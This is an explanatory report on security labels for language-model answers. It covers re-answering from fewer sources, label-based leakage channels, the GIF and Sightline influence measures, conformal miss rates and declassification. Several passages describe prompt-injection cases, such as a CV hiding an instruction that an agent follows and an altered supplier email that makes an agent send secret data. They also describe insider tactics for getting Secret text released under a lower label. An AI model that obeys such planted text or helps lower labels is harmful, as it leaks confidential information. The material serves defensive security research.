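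Governments have had a comparable problem with paper and electronic files for decades. Lauren Harper calls US overclassification rampant and says a broken declassification system makes it worse, in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026). Harper argues that together these problems keep lawmakers and the public from learning whether the government's actions are lawful, effective or financially responsible. The institute campaigns for free expression, so this is an advocate's assessment. The US defense department has introduced a new system to make the growing volume of classified material easier to manage, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

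The comparison is imperfect because officials may overclassify to avoid blame or embarrassment, and software has no such motive. But an official decides on one document at a time, while a company's language model may write thousands of answers a day and apply the join to each. This would add to the backlog much faster than people could review it.

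## Lowering a label by answering again from fewer sources

If a model did not need a restricted document to answer a question, a system can answer again without it and give the new answer a lower label. The new label is still the join of the sources' labels, but there are fewer sources. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed this method, called permissive propagation, in 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It can bring a label back down, whereas the careful arrangement of agents that Gregory and colleagues simulated can only slow the rise of labels.

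### The test and the second answer

The system first answers from everything in the context. It then checks how likely the model would have been to write the same answer with fewer documents. The measure is perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T).

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. If it gives every token 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

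Write x for the question and instructions, C for all the documents in the context, and y for the first answer. For a lower label L, write C_L for the documents whose labels L dominates. The system accepts L if

perplexity(y | x, C_L) ≤ perplexity(y | x, C) + λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the operator sets. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Generate y from x and C.
2. Search for labels that pass the test and have no lower label that also passes.
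3. Choose one of them, discard y, and generate a new answer from x and C_L alone.
4. Release the new answer with the label L.

If no lower label passes, the system keeps y and labels it with the join of all the labels. L must also dominate the labels of everything that stays in the second run, such as the question and the base weights. Earlier messages count as documents, so removing a memo also means removing any earlier message that summarizes it.

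Suppose the laboratory's chemist asks which solvent to use, and the context holds a public textbook page and the Confidential {B} memo. The model names ethanol, and its answer has a perplexity of 1.25. With a tolerance of 0.2, the public label passes if the same answer's perplexity without the memo is at most 1.45. If the textbook also recommends ethanol, that perplexity might be 1.33, so the system writes a new answer from the textbook alone, which all 40 staff may read. If only the memo mentions ethanol, the perplexity might be 2.5, and the first answer stays Confidential {B}.

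This also helps with some of the harmless content in restricted documents. If the memo and a public web page are both in the context and both give a client's postal address, the system can take the address from the web page, and nobody has to judge whether it is sensitive.

### Four documents with separate labels

The search is harder when the labels have no ranking. In an example from Siddiqui and colleagues, four documents each have their own label:

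- A gives person 1's social security number and date of birth.
- B gives person 2's social security number.
- C gives person 2's date of birth.
- D gives both facts about person 2.

The question covers both facts about both people. The search starts with all four documents and removes them one at a time. We assume that the first answer fails the test if any of the facts is missing.

| Documents kept | Missing facts | Result |
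|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | both facts about person 1 | fails |
| A, C, D | none | passes |
| A, B, D | none | passes |
| A, B, C | none | passes |
| A, D | none | passes |
| A, C | person 2's social security number | fails |
| A, B | person 2's date of birth | fails |

Once B, C and D fail together, the search can skip every smaller set drawn from them, because removing more documents cannot supply the missing facts. It can also skip A alone, because A and C together failed. Seven tests therefore determine the results for all 15 smaller sets, including the empty one. Two labels remain, {A, B, C} and {A, D}, and neither dominates the other. The system has to choose one, for instance the one that more of the intended readers are cleared for.

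The shortcut assumes that a set of documents never does worse than a smaller set drawn from it. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption typically fails for real models. A distracting document can make the right answer less likely, so a set may fail even though a smaller set within it would pass. The search then misses the smaller set and leaves the label higher than necessary.

### When the search becomes expensive

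The number of tests depends on how many different labels there are and how they are ranked, not on the number of documents. Twenty documents with two ranked labels need one test, and a ranked list of six labels needs at most five. But n unranked labels can form 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra label doubles the number of possible tests. Fourteen such labels can form 16,384 combinations.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the method for needing 16 to 64 extra model calls with a typical lattice of four to six levels. Those figures are 2⁴ and 2⁶, which fit four to six compartments that can combine freely but are too high for levels in a single ranking.

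Each test also takes less compute than writing an answer, because the model only scores existing text. If the labels form a single ranking, the system can put the documents at the end of the prompt, ordered from least to most restricted. Each test then drops documents from the end, and the system can reuse its stored calculations for the rest of the prompt. It can also stop a test early once the answer becomes too unlikely.

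The order of the documents affects security as well as speed. A model's stored calculations for a passage depend on every passage before it. If a restricted memo came before a public page, reusing the page's stored calculations would let the memo influence the second answer.

If the system knows in advance which label the answer must have, it can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below that label. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore see the search as mainly useful when the answer's later use is unknown, such as when someone may forward an email or a system stores an answer for reuse.

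### Why the system must discard the first answer

Releasing the first answer with the lower label would save time, but it would be unsafe even when the test finds that the answer's perplexity is almost as low with only the permitted documents. Perplexity averages over the whole answer, so one revealing word barely changes it. Suppose a 100-token answer has a perplexity of 1.25, and the restricted memo supplies a single token, part of a client's code name. If removing the memo cuts that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged, the perplexity rises only to 1.34. That is well within a tolerance of 0.2, so the system would release the first answer and reveal the code name to people who are not cleared for it.

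The second answer cannot copy the code name from the memo, because the memo is no longer in the context. This is true even if the search estimated the documents' influence badly. If the search drops a necessary document, the new answer may be vague or wrong. In the example with four documents, a system that dropped A might make up a social security number for person 1, but it could not copy the real one from A.

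The protection comes from the second run, so it doesn't depend on how the system picks the documents. RTBAS, an agent system by Zhong and colleagues, picks them before answering. A second language model or a small trained network reads the conversation and marks the parts that the next step needs. RTBAS joins the labels of those parts, hides everything whose label the join does not dominate, and then lets the agent's model continue. Zhong and colleagues argue, for the same reason, that a mistake in picking can make the agent less useful but cannot compromise security.

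Both systems still need correct labels. RTBAS treats text with no label as public and trusted, so a restricted file that someone forgot to label would stay visible. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabeled documents the strictest label, which avoids this.

Before the second run, the system should also repeat the search using only the permitted documents, because a restricted memo may have pushed a public page out of the first results.

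### Three experiments with Llama-2

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on the versions of Meta's Llama-2 model with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. They compared it with asking the model which documents had influenced the answer.

The first experiment used invented records like those in the four-document example. The researchers spread people's social security numbers and dates of birth over 128 documents, each with its own label, and wrote 64 questions. Each context held 14 documents, including all those needed to answer the question. The search had to find every minimal combination and no others.

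The second used the 240 pairs of news articles described earlier, with 647 questions whose labels could be improved. The third consisted of 40 handwritten conversations in which an agent searched the web, email or a calendar. The untrustworthy result was unnecessary in 20 of them, so their labels could be improved, but the other 20 needed it.

| Measure | Method | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
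| Invented records: all minimal labels found | search | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| | asking the model | 1.6% | 12.7% |
| News: improvable labels correctly improved | search | 56.7% | 39.3% |
| Agent: improvable labels improved | search | 85% | 95% |
| | asking the model | 45% | 80% |

On the invented records, the search was exactly right for 55 of the 64 questions, or 86%. Without a rule that discarded combinations containing a document with little average effect, the score was 81%. Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a kNN-LM, a model that blends its own predictions with the words that followed similar passages in the documents. The kNN-LM found all the minimal labels for only 53% of questions with the small model and 58% with the large one.

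These results may overstate how well the method works in ordinary use. In the first two experiments, the system scored the correct answer from the dataset rather than one the model had written. The results also depended heavily on the tolerance, and Siddiqui and colleagues report trying many settings on the same questions. A tolerance fixed in advance might do worse on new material.

The news articles were harder. The small model correctly improved 367 of the 647 labels (57%). In about 23% of the cases where it improved a label, it dropped an article that the correct answer needed. When an ordinary search program chose the articles, the share of labels correctly improved fell to 50%, and the error rate rose to 30%. Under the rule for discarding the first answer, these errors would make answers worse but would not give an untrustworthy answer a trusted label.

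Only the agent experiment tested the model's own answers and had the model generate new ones. The search improved 17 of the 20 improvable labels with the small model and 19 with the large one. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much wording it shared with a reference answer. Removing an unnecessary source changed the score by at most 0.03, while removing a necessary one lowered it by more than 0.3. When the correct answers replaced the model's own, the search improved all 20 labels and made no mistakes.

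Asking the 70B model worked for 16 of those 20 conversations, three fewer than the search. It did much better than asking the 7B model in both experiments that compared them. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and stronger models may well have come closer to matching the search, at least when there are only two labels. Asking takes much less computation than searching many combinations, and the system can still discard the first answer and write a new one.

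The January 2026 revision still reports results only for Llama-2. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measured influence on newer models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, but did not test answering again from fewer sources. RTBAS offers the closest later test. On AgentDojo, it stopped every targeted prompt injection and completed only 2% fewer tasks under attack. In separate tests of accidental leaks, the tool calls it ran without asking the user matched those of an ideal system in all but one task.

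Siddiqui and colleagues note that an attacker could also interfere with the search by adding distracting, unreliable text to the sources until the system can no longer improve the label. This would make the answers less useful without making the label wrong.

### What the choice of label reveals

The second answer contains nothing from the excluded documents, but those documents helped determine its label. Suppose someone asks an agent whether a company is about to merge and tells it to post the answer in a public channel if the label allows. The agent's context contains a Secret memo and a public article in which the company denies any talks.

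| The memo | First answer | Does the article explain it? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks have ended | no | yes | "No", from the article |
| The deal closes on Friday | yes | no | nothing |

Only the memo has changed, yet the public sees a different result. Anyone who knows how the system works can infer from the lack of an answer that the memo contradicts the article. This violates noninterference, even though none of the memo's text reached the channel.

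Each answer with two possible labels reveals at most one bit this way, but repeated questions can reveal more. An attacker who could ask yes-or-no questions about a salary, each alongside a public page containing the answer "no", could identify one of 100,000 possible salaries with 17 questions. The attacker would need to repeat some questions if the model made errors. With 14 unranked labels, a single visible label could reveal up to 14 bits.

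If the system checks the asker's clearance before retrieval, the model reads only documents that the asker may see, so the asker cannot learn anything forbidden this way. The leak arises when other people see the answer, see its label or see that the answer is missing. This could happen with a shared store of past answers, which Siddiqui and colleagues suggest as a use for their method. A reader with a low clearance could learn something from whether the store holds an answer that the reader may see.

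Security researchers knew about this problem long before language models. *All Your IFCException Are Belong To Us* (Hriţcu, Greenberg and colleagues, 2013) describes labels that vary at run time as a well-known way to leak information. In its simplest example, a program always returns the same empty value, but labels it Secret if a secret bit is 1 and Top Secret if the bit is 0. Both labels are high enough for the content, but anyone who can see the label learns the bit.

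Their two remedies are to keep secrets from affecting the label and to keep anyone from observing it. The second is hard to maintain, since even an error message can reveal that a label was too high. They therefore require the program to choose a result's label before it looks at any secrets. If that label proves too low, the program records the error inside the protected result, which hides the failure from people who aren't allowed to see the result.

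*On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2015) takes a related approach and gives each changeable label a second label that specifies who may learn the first. Permissive propagation chooses its label after reading every document, so the choice should carry the join of all their labels. In the merger example, only people cleared for the memo could then learn whether the system had lowered the label, and the agent could not act on the choice in public.

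*Permissive runtime information flow control in the presence of exceptions* (Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of Fenton's program to show that watching only for changes in labels is not enough, because the leak happens in the run where a variable's label stays low. One remedy stops the program whenever a choice that depends on a secret would raise a public variable's label. A less restrictive one lets the program continue but marks the variable as "partially leaked", meaning that its label might have been different if the secrets had been different. The program must stop if it later makes a choice based on that variable. An answer released under permissive propagation has the same weakness, since its label might also have been different if the restricted documents had been different.

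Some agent systems track such choices. Girrens and Wang's SPA, for example, adds the label of whatever a decision depended on to every value produced as a result. Under this rule, the second answer would again carry the labels of all the original documents, because the system read them all to decide which to use. Permissive propagation is therefore closer to the explicit secrecy that FIDES guarantees than to noninterference.

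The January 2026 revision does not discuss the label as an information channel. Siddiqui and colleagues claim a hard safety guarantee, which is justified for the documents that enter the second run but does not cover how those documents are chosen. RTBAS has the same gap, because its screening step reads the whole conversation before setting a label. Another agent system, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), limits a similar leak. Its checker compares a proposed output with the protected records and returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", without an explanation that might reveal something about the records. The result can still convey one bit to an outsider who sees it.

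Siddiqui and colleagues mention two ideas that would close the channel, although they raise them for other reasons. The first is to fix the output's label in advance and retrieve only documents at or below it. The second is secure multi-execution, which runs a program once for each label, using only the data that label allows. For the merger question, the public run would always answer "no" from the article, and a separate Secret run would use the memo. The public answer might be wrong, but the memo could not affect whether it appeared. An organization that finds these options too burdensome could limit how many lowered answers an outsider can see, to cap the number of bits that leak.

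### Answering again with an adapter switched off

The same test can work for adapters. Siddiqui and colleagues tested it only on documents, but their definition compares the probabilities of an answer and doesn't specify what kind of model produced them. A system can compute the first answer's probability with an adapter switched off and, if it is still high enough, generate a new answer without that adapter. The new answer's label then leaves out the adapter's training data.

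In the laboratory, the chemist's answer depends on the adapter trained on project A's notebooks and on the memo from project B. Suppose both sources recommend the same uncommon solvent, the context contains no textbook page, and the tolerance is again 0.2:

| Adapter | Memo | Perplexity of the first answer | Label | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | included | 1.25 | Confidential {A, B} | 3 |
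| on | removed | 1.31 | Confidential {A} | 12 |
| off | included | 1.38 | Confidential {B} | 9 |
| off | removed | 1.90 | Public { } | 40 |

Either source is enough to answer the question, but the base model alone is not. The system could keep the adapter, drop the memo and write an answer that twelve people are allowed to read instead of three. Those readers could infer that the memo did not strongly contradict the notebooks, since otherwise the label would probably have stayed at {A, B}.

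Unlike a document, an adapter often changes a model's style as well as the information it can draw on. Switching it off can make the first answer's wording unlikely even if the adapter contributed no facts, so the label stays too high. A larger tolerance would allow for this but would also let the system drop adapters that the answer depends on. Operators would probably have to tune the tolerance for each adapter.

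The second run must also exclude the adapter's influence. The system cannot reuse stored calculations from the first run, because the adapter affected them. If the operator had merged several adapters into one, the system must merge them again without the excluded one. It must also rerun any gate with that adapter left out, and verify that no part of the adapter ran.

An operator cannot switch off the base weights in this way, so the second answer's label must be at least as restrictive as theirs, unless the system generates that answer with a different base model trained only on public data.

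## Measuring which inputs influenced an output

Answering again from fewer sources takes a second run and gives the user a different answer from the first. A system could instead keep the first answer, measure how much each input influenced it, and drop the labels of inputs that had no effect. The estimate that 12 to 14% of inputs leave no trace in the output suggests that some labels are unnecessary. But the model wrote the first answer with every restricted document in its context, so if the measurement fails to detect a document's influence, text from that document is released under a label that is too low.

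### Nudging a passage's embedding

Štorek and colleagues introduced Geometric Information Flow (GIF) in June 2026. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. GIF estimates how adding a little random noise to the embeddings of one passage would affect the probabilities for the next token. If the probabilities would barely change, the next token carries almost no information about the noise, and the passage gets a low score.

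The score is an estimated upper limit, in bits, on what the next token can reveal about the noise:

GIF = ½ log₂ det(I + τM), where M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

- τ is the variance of the noise, which sets how large the nudges are.
- J is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each number of the passage's embeddings on the model's final internal state.
- W is the matrix that turns this state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
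- F is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of next-token probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. It converts changes in the scores into a measure of how distinguishable the new probabilities are from the old ones.
- I is the identity matrix, det is the determinant, and ᵀ marks a transposed matrix.

The score equals ½ log₂(1 + τλ₁) + ½ log₂(1 + τλ₂) + …, where λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of M. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly nudges in one direction move the probabilities. If τ is 1 and only two directions have any effect, with eigenvalues of 15 and 3, the passage scores 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

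Nobody can compute the exact information for a large model. Štorek and colleagues therefore replaced the model with a simpler channel that multiplies the nudge by a fixed matrix and adds Gaussian noise. The formula is exact for that channel. They chose the matrix so that small nudges are as easy to detect in the channel's output as in the real model's.

In one example, an agent is told to screen job applicants for at least five years of professional experience with Python and machine learning. An applicant with two years of JavaScript experience hides an instruction in his CV to recommend him anyway, at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the screening criteria and 16 to the rest of the context. The ranking shows that untrusted text had the most influence on the decision, but deciding whether a passage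 that scores 16 bits may lose its label also requires a cutoff.

### What the proof covers

A computer-checked proof shows that the true information about the nudge is at most the GIF score plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The proof assumes that the model's internal state responds almost linearly to small nudges, so it covers only tiny changes around one prompt. Replacing "approved" with "rejected" in a memo is a jump to a different embedding, and the proof doesn't bound the effect of such a jump on the answer. It also doesn't verify any deployed model.

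Computing the score exactly would take thousands of passes through the model for each output token, so Štorek and colleagues estimate the sum of the eigenvalues from a few random probes. They also computed the exact sums for 150 tokens, and even the roughest estimate ranked the inputs in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

They then tested whether the highest-scoring input tokens could separate runs in which an agent broke a rule from runs in which it didn't. The AgentDojo and MSB benchmarks cover prompt injection, and AgentDAM covers web agents that disclose private data. The results below are averaged over six open models. Each is the probability that a run with a violation scores higher than a run without one, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover cutoffs from the top 5 to the top 50 tokens.

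| Benchmark | GIF | Attention method from RTBAS |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (injection) | 0.75–0.91 | 0.56–0.84 |
| MSB (injection) | 0.84–0.92 | 0.53–0.76 |
| AgentDAM (disclosure) | 0.64–0.75 | 0.54–0.57 |

GIF did better than attention on average, and slightly better than asking GPT-5.5 which tokens mattered, at about a ninth of the cost. But its weakest results were on disclosure, the problem that secrecy labels address. The test measured how well GIF ranks inputs, using the benchmarks' own record of which tokens were malicious or private. A system that drops labels would still have to choose the score below which an input's label can be dropped.

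### Attention in RTBAS

The attention method in that comparison comes from RTBAS, the 2025 agent system that marks the relevant parts of a conversation and hides the rest. When a language model computes a token, each of its many attention heads gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1, then combines information from them in those proportions. A large weight on a passage suggests that it influenced the output.

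In one version of RTBAS, the agent's model drafts a reply, and a small open model then reads the conversation and the draft. RTBAS multiplies each of the small model's attention weights by how strongly the draft's likelihood depends on that weight. A small trained network uses summaries of these products for each passage to predict whether the draft depended on that passage. Zhong and colleagues built the training and test data from 40 AgentDojo tasks, and the network was right on 81% of the test data.

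They also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a stored credit card. A system that always asks for confirmation did so needlessly in 11 of them. The attention version asked needlessly in 6, and a version that uses a language model to identify which passages matter did so in 3. Both versions failed to ask in 4 tasks where they should have. The language model version attached exactly the right set of private categories to 70% of tool calls. The attention version did so for 57%, no better than attaching every category.

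These error rates are tolerable in RTBAS, which writes the reply again without the hidden passages, but not in a system that keeps the draft and only drops labels.

### Which reads are uses

Sightline, which Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, also reads attention, but it is meant for labeling existing answers. It relies on the fact that transformers, the standard design for language models, move information from one token's position to another's only through attention. Xu and colleagues proved that if no attention route leads from a passage to the answer, small changes to the passage have no effect on the answer.

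That fact alone removes no labels, because attention heads read every input at least a little. They also read many inputs that the answer doesn't use. In one example, a prompt contains a user's query, which determines a short answer, and a delimiter, which doesn't. The model reads both. Sightline has to learn the difference, and it works in three steps:

1. Run the model once over the recorded prompt and answer. For each input, record how much weight every attention head gives it while producing the answer, as an average, a peak and a share of the whole prompt. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so each input gets 3,456 numbers.
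2. Combine the numbers into one score with a logistic regression, trained on examples in which language models had judged whether the answer used the input. Some heads count against an input. In the example, the query scores +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.
3. Drop the input's label if the score is below a threshold.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose the developers have 999 examples of inputs that influenced an answer, each from a different software project. They sort these inputs' scores and use the tenth lowest as the threshold. If a new influential input resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that its score falls below the threshold and Sightline wrongly drops its label is therefore at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The developers take only one example per project because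 errors on inputs from the same project tend to occur together.

Xu and colleagues tested this on prompts from 2,103 families of open-source repositories (a family is a repository and its copies). None had appeared in training. With the threshold set for a 1% miss rate, Sightline missed about 1% of the influential inputs and dropped 43.9 to 65.6% of the needless labels, depending on the model. The best of seven other methods dropped 22.4 to 37.7%. Sightline dropped almost as many when the threshold was set using a different collection of prompts. It also kept the labels of all 476 inputs whose unique planted names, numbers or web addresses appeared word for word in the answer.

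The method takes at most 0.2 seconds to read a recorded answer, and recording attention while the model writes adds about 2% to the writing time. It is about as accurate when an open model reads a closed model's answers as when a model reads its own. Štorek and colleagues similarly found that a model with 0.6 billion weights could stand in for one 200 times larger.

Removing most of the needless labels makes the labels only slightly more usable, because most inputs do influence the answer. Suppose 13 of 100 inputs have no effect. Dropping 60% of their labels removes about 8. Wrongly dropping 1% of the other 87 labels removes about one more, so about one dropped label in ten is a mistake. In the earlier example, where 5% of documents were restricted and each answer drew on 20, the share of restricted answers would fall only from 64% to about 61%.

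Agent runs have more needless labels to remove. Xu and colleagues replayed 120 steps of a Qwen3-8B agent that was under attack in AgentDojo and compared each tool call with the inputs the agent had read. With a looser target of 5% for this test, Sightline missed 3.9% of the real influences and removed 50.0% of the needless labels, compared with 38.3% for the next-best method. Under a policy that blocked consequential actions based on untrusted data, none of the 34 attacks succeeded.

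### How a decisive input can score almost zero

Xu and colleagues argue that GIF fails on the inputs that most clearly decide an answer. The matrix F in GIF's formula shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain of the next token, and the score shrinks with it. They show this with a model that has only two possible tokens, for which a merger serves as a concrete example.

Suppose a Secret memo says whether a merger will go ahead, and the model answers "yes" or "no". Let the memo's embedding be a single number u, which is 1 if the merger is on and −1 if it is off. The model gives "yes" a score of 20u and "no" a score of 0, so

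P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20u)) and M = 400 × P(yes) × P(no).

| u | P(yes) | Likelier answer | M | GIF score with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999998 | yes | 0.00000082 | 0.0000006 bits |
| 0 | 0.5 | neither | 100 | 3.3 bits |
| −1 | 0.000000002 | no | 0.00000082 | 0.0000006 bits |

The memo alone decides the answer. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, a reader who sees "yes" learns one bit, yet the memo scores less than a millionth of a bit. Simpler measures based on the gradient, the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes with u, fail in the same way because the gradient here is only 0.000000041. The result is consistent with the proof for GIF, which covers nudges much smaller than the distance from 1 to −1. The score in the middle row is too high, at 3.3 bits, since a yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one. GIF scores are therefore a poor measure of how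 many bits of a secret got out.

Such certainty is common. In one in five of its outputs, Qwen3-8B gave other tokens less than 1% of the probability on average. Short decisions such as "approved" or "no" are often this certain, and they can reveal a secret without quoting any of it.

Deleting the memo and measuring the change would catch this case, because the answer would no longer be a near-certain "yes". But deleting one document at a time fails when two documents share the same content. Suppose two Secret memos both contain a client's code name, and the answer repeats it. Removing either memo leaves the answer unchanged, because the model can take the name from the other. A system that tests each document separately would drop both labels and release the code name as Public. The search for a lower label described in the previous section avoids this mistake because it removes every document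 above the proposed label at once.

Xu and colleagues also prove that attention weights can similarly miss an influential input. Suppose an attention head divides its weight between the memo and a neutral token, and the memo's share is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20u)), where u depends on the memo's content. The model says "yes" if the head attends to the memo and "no" otherwise. When u is −1, the memo gets about two billionths of the weight, but it still caused the "no" because its content lowered its share. This resembles the skipped assignment in Denning's two-line program. Xu and colleagues found nothing so extreme in their data. In the Qwen3-8B test, each of the 11,746 influential inputs received at least 1% of the weight in at least 11 heads.

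The next table compares four methods on the repository prompts. Accuracy is the average of the F1 scores for influential and unused inputs. Labeling everything scores about 47 on this measure. The two middle columns give the percentage chance that an influential input ranks above an unused one, so guessing would score 50. The ranges cover four models.

| Method | Accuracy | Content repeated twice more | Most confident fifth of outputs | Needless labels dropped at a 1% miss target |
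|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81–87 | 99–100 | 91–96 | 44–66% |
| RTBAS attention | 73–74 | 84–99 | 83–89 | 15–29% |
| Deleting one input | 75–79 | 54–69 | 84–89 | 13–19% |
| GIF, over 32 tokens | 60–68 | 63–74 | 63–75 | 1–12% |

GIF drops few labels in the last column because many decisive inputs score close to zero. To miss only 1% of decisive inputs, the operator must set the threshold so low that hardly any unused inputs fall below it.

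The two research groups also disagree about RTBAS. Štorek and colleagues found that GIF beat RTBAS's attention method on average, while Xu and colleagues found the opposite. Each group wrote its own version of the other methods and tested something different. The GIF tests measured whether malicious or private tokens rank high when an agent breaks a rule, while the Sightline tests measured whether an answer used each input at all. Deciding which labels to keep is closer to the second task, so the evidence favors Sightline for that purpose. An independent comparison would make the case stronger, since each group's method did best in that group's own tests.

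### What a 1% miss rate means for classified data

If an organization's model writes 1,000 answers a day whose labels each depend on a single Secret document, then at a 1% miss rate the organization would release about ten of them a day under too low a label. An answer influenced by two documents with the same label would be safer, because it keeps the correct label if Sightline misses only one. Answers that combine three compartments would be at greater risk, since missing any one of the three sources makes the label too low.

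Guaranteeing a much lower miss rate quickly becomes impractical. A rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 labeled examples from different projects, and at that minimum the threshold is the lowest score among them. A rate of 1 in 1,000,000 requires at least 999,999, while the whole test collection had 2,103 families. With fewer examples than the minimum, the procedure sets no threshold and drops no labels.

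The promised miss rate is also an average, and misses are more common in some groups of outputs than in others. When Xu and colleagues set the overall miss rate at 5% for Qwen3-8B, Sightline missed 10.1% of influential inputs in the most confident fifth of outputs. Setting a separate threshold for each fifth corrected this and still removed 42.5 to 61.0% of needless labels at the 1% target. But an operator can set separate thresholds only for groups chosen in advance, and can't tell from the average whether misses are concentrated in one compartment's documents or one kind of question.

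The 1% miss rate is measured against labels that contain errors, since the three language models that provided them agreed substantially but not perfectly before discussing their answers. They judged whether an answer visibly reflected an input, so an input may count as unused because the model being tested refused the request. But if a restricted memo caused the refusal, the refusal reveals something about the memo.

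Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem, because the calculation with 999 examples works only if new cases resemble the old ones, and an attacker can choose cases that don't. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, set a conformal guarantee to hold for 90% of a language model's answers, but it held for only 74% after they added misleading context. On the questions most exposed to the attack, the rate at which a similar guarantee held fell from 87% to 47%, while the overall average that an operator would monitor stayed at 76%. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) proves that an attack can push the real rate arbitrarily far below the promised one. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), imperceptible changes to the inputs drastically lowered the real rate.

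None of these attacks targeted Sightline, and the ones in its agent test tried to hijack the agent rather than hide an input's influence. An insider who wanted to get Secret text out under a lower label could, for example, phrase questions so that the answers are short and confident, or reword the same question until a label drops. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, he would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 95% chance in about 300.

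Operators can prepare for attacks they have thought of and can imitate. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that setting the threshold on attacked examples can keep the guarantee near its target over a range of attack strengths.

A structural guarantee holds for unusual cases as well as typical ones. SPA, the agent system by Girrens and Wang, keeps the labels of all the inputs to a model step. It doesn't estimate influence, so an attacker has no estimate to manipulate. However, this causes the over-labeling that Sightline is designed to reduce.

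An organization could let Sightline choose the documents for a second answer, as RTBAS does with its own screener. This would take much less computation than searching through combinations of labels, and a wrong score could not release a hidden document's text. The choice of label would still leak a small amount of information.

Keeping the original answer and relying on the 1% figure makes more sense where an occasional mistake is tolerable, for example between a company's General and Public levels. It makes less sense for Secret documents, or for compartments that keep competing clients apart, because even one mistake there is a disclosure that can't be undone.

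## Declassifying outputs

The methods described so far lower an answer's label when a restricted source had little or no effect on the answer. But some answers should be released even though they depend on a restricted source. For example, a customer may need a single figure from an internal file. Someone with authority then has to approve showing the figure to people who aren't cleared for the file. Deliberately lowering a label this way is called declassification.

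Some programs would be useless without declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a password check in *Declassification*. Even a failed login reveals that the password isn't what the user typed. Under strict noninterference, the program therefore couldn't respond differently to right and wrong passwords.

### Trusted subjects

The Bell-LaPadula model exempts programs called trusted subjects from the rule against writing to lower security levels. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) defines this exemption precisely, giving each program a fixed clearance and a current label that the clearance must dominate.

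| Program | May read a file if | May write to a file if |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | its current label dominates the file's label | the file's label dominates its current label |
| Trusted | its clearance dominates the file's label | no restriction |

A trusted editing program with a Top Secret clearance can open a Top Secret report and save a shortened version as Secret. Security then depends on the program putting information only into files with suitable labels, and the model has no rule for checking that it does. *Multilevel Security* points out that the model also doesn't specify how the system should protect such a program from tampering.

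A language model would make a poor trusted subject, because nobody can verify in advance what it will write and a hidden instruction in a document can change its behavior. A small conventional program is a better choice. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value, such as a file path or a time interval, but only trusted code can release it. The code converts the proposal to a standard form, checks it against trusted data and issues a release that is valid for one destination field. The model's free-form explanations cannot be released this way. The design is mainly meant to stop untrusted text from triggering actions, but the same division of work would also suit declassifying secrets.

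### Who may release what, and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify declassification rules by who releases information, what they release, when they release it and where in the system the release happens. Suppose the laboratory's memo from project B reports that a solvent gave off toxic fumes, and people on project A use the same solvent. A rule might let the head of project B, once B's client has agreed, release the warning but not the name of the compound B was making. The rule might also require the release to go through one program that logs every use.

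A rule that leaves out one of these parts can fail. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a rule lets a shop record up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase but doesn't specify who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them can learn all 16 digits in four purchases by picking different ones each time.

"What" can be defined precisely. Suppose a program may release only the value of some expression e, such as an average salary. The program satisfies a property called delimited release if

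its public output is the same for any two sets of data that have the same public part and the same value of e.

Suppose a program may release only e, the average of three secret salaries. Its output must then be the same for any two sets of salaries with the same average, such as $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, or three salaries of $50,000. A program that publishes the average follows this rule. A program that publishes the highest salary breaks it, because it gives $60,000 for the first set and $50,000 for the second. If nothing may be released, e is a constant and the rule becomes ordinary noninterference.

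*Agent libOS* (2026) limits each approval to one release and ties it to the sending agent, the destination, the exact content, the versions of the source documents and the current policy. The agent needs a new approval if it changes a word or someone updates a source. This would prevent the earlier problem, where permission to send Alice one summary became a general permission to send mail. These limits can't control what Alice does with the summary after she receives it.

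### Keeping untrusted text out of the decision

An attacker who can't read a secret may still be able to influence which secret gets released. Suppose the chemist tells her agent to read a supplier's email and send whatever figure the supplier requests from project A's notebooks. The supplier asks how much solvent the laboratory used. An attacker who can alter the email changes the request to the yield of the reaction, and the agent sends that instead.

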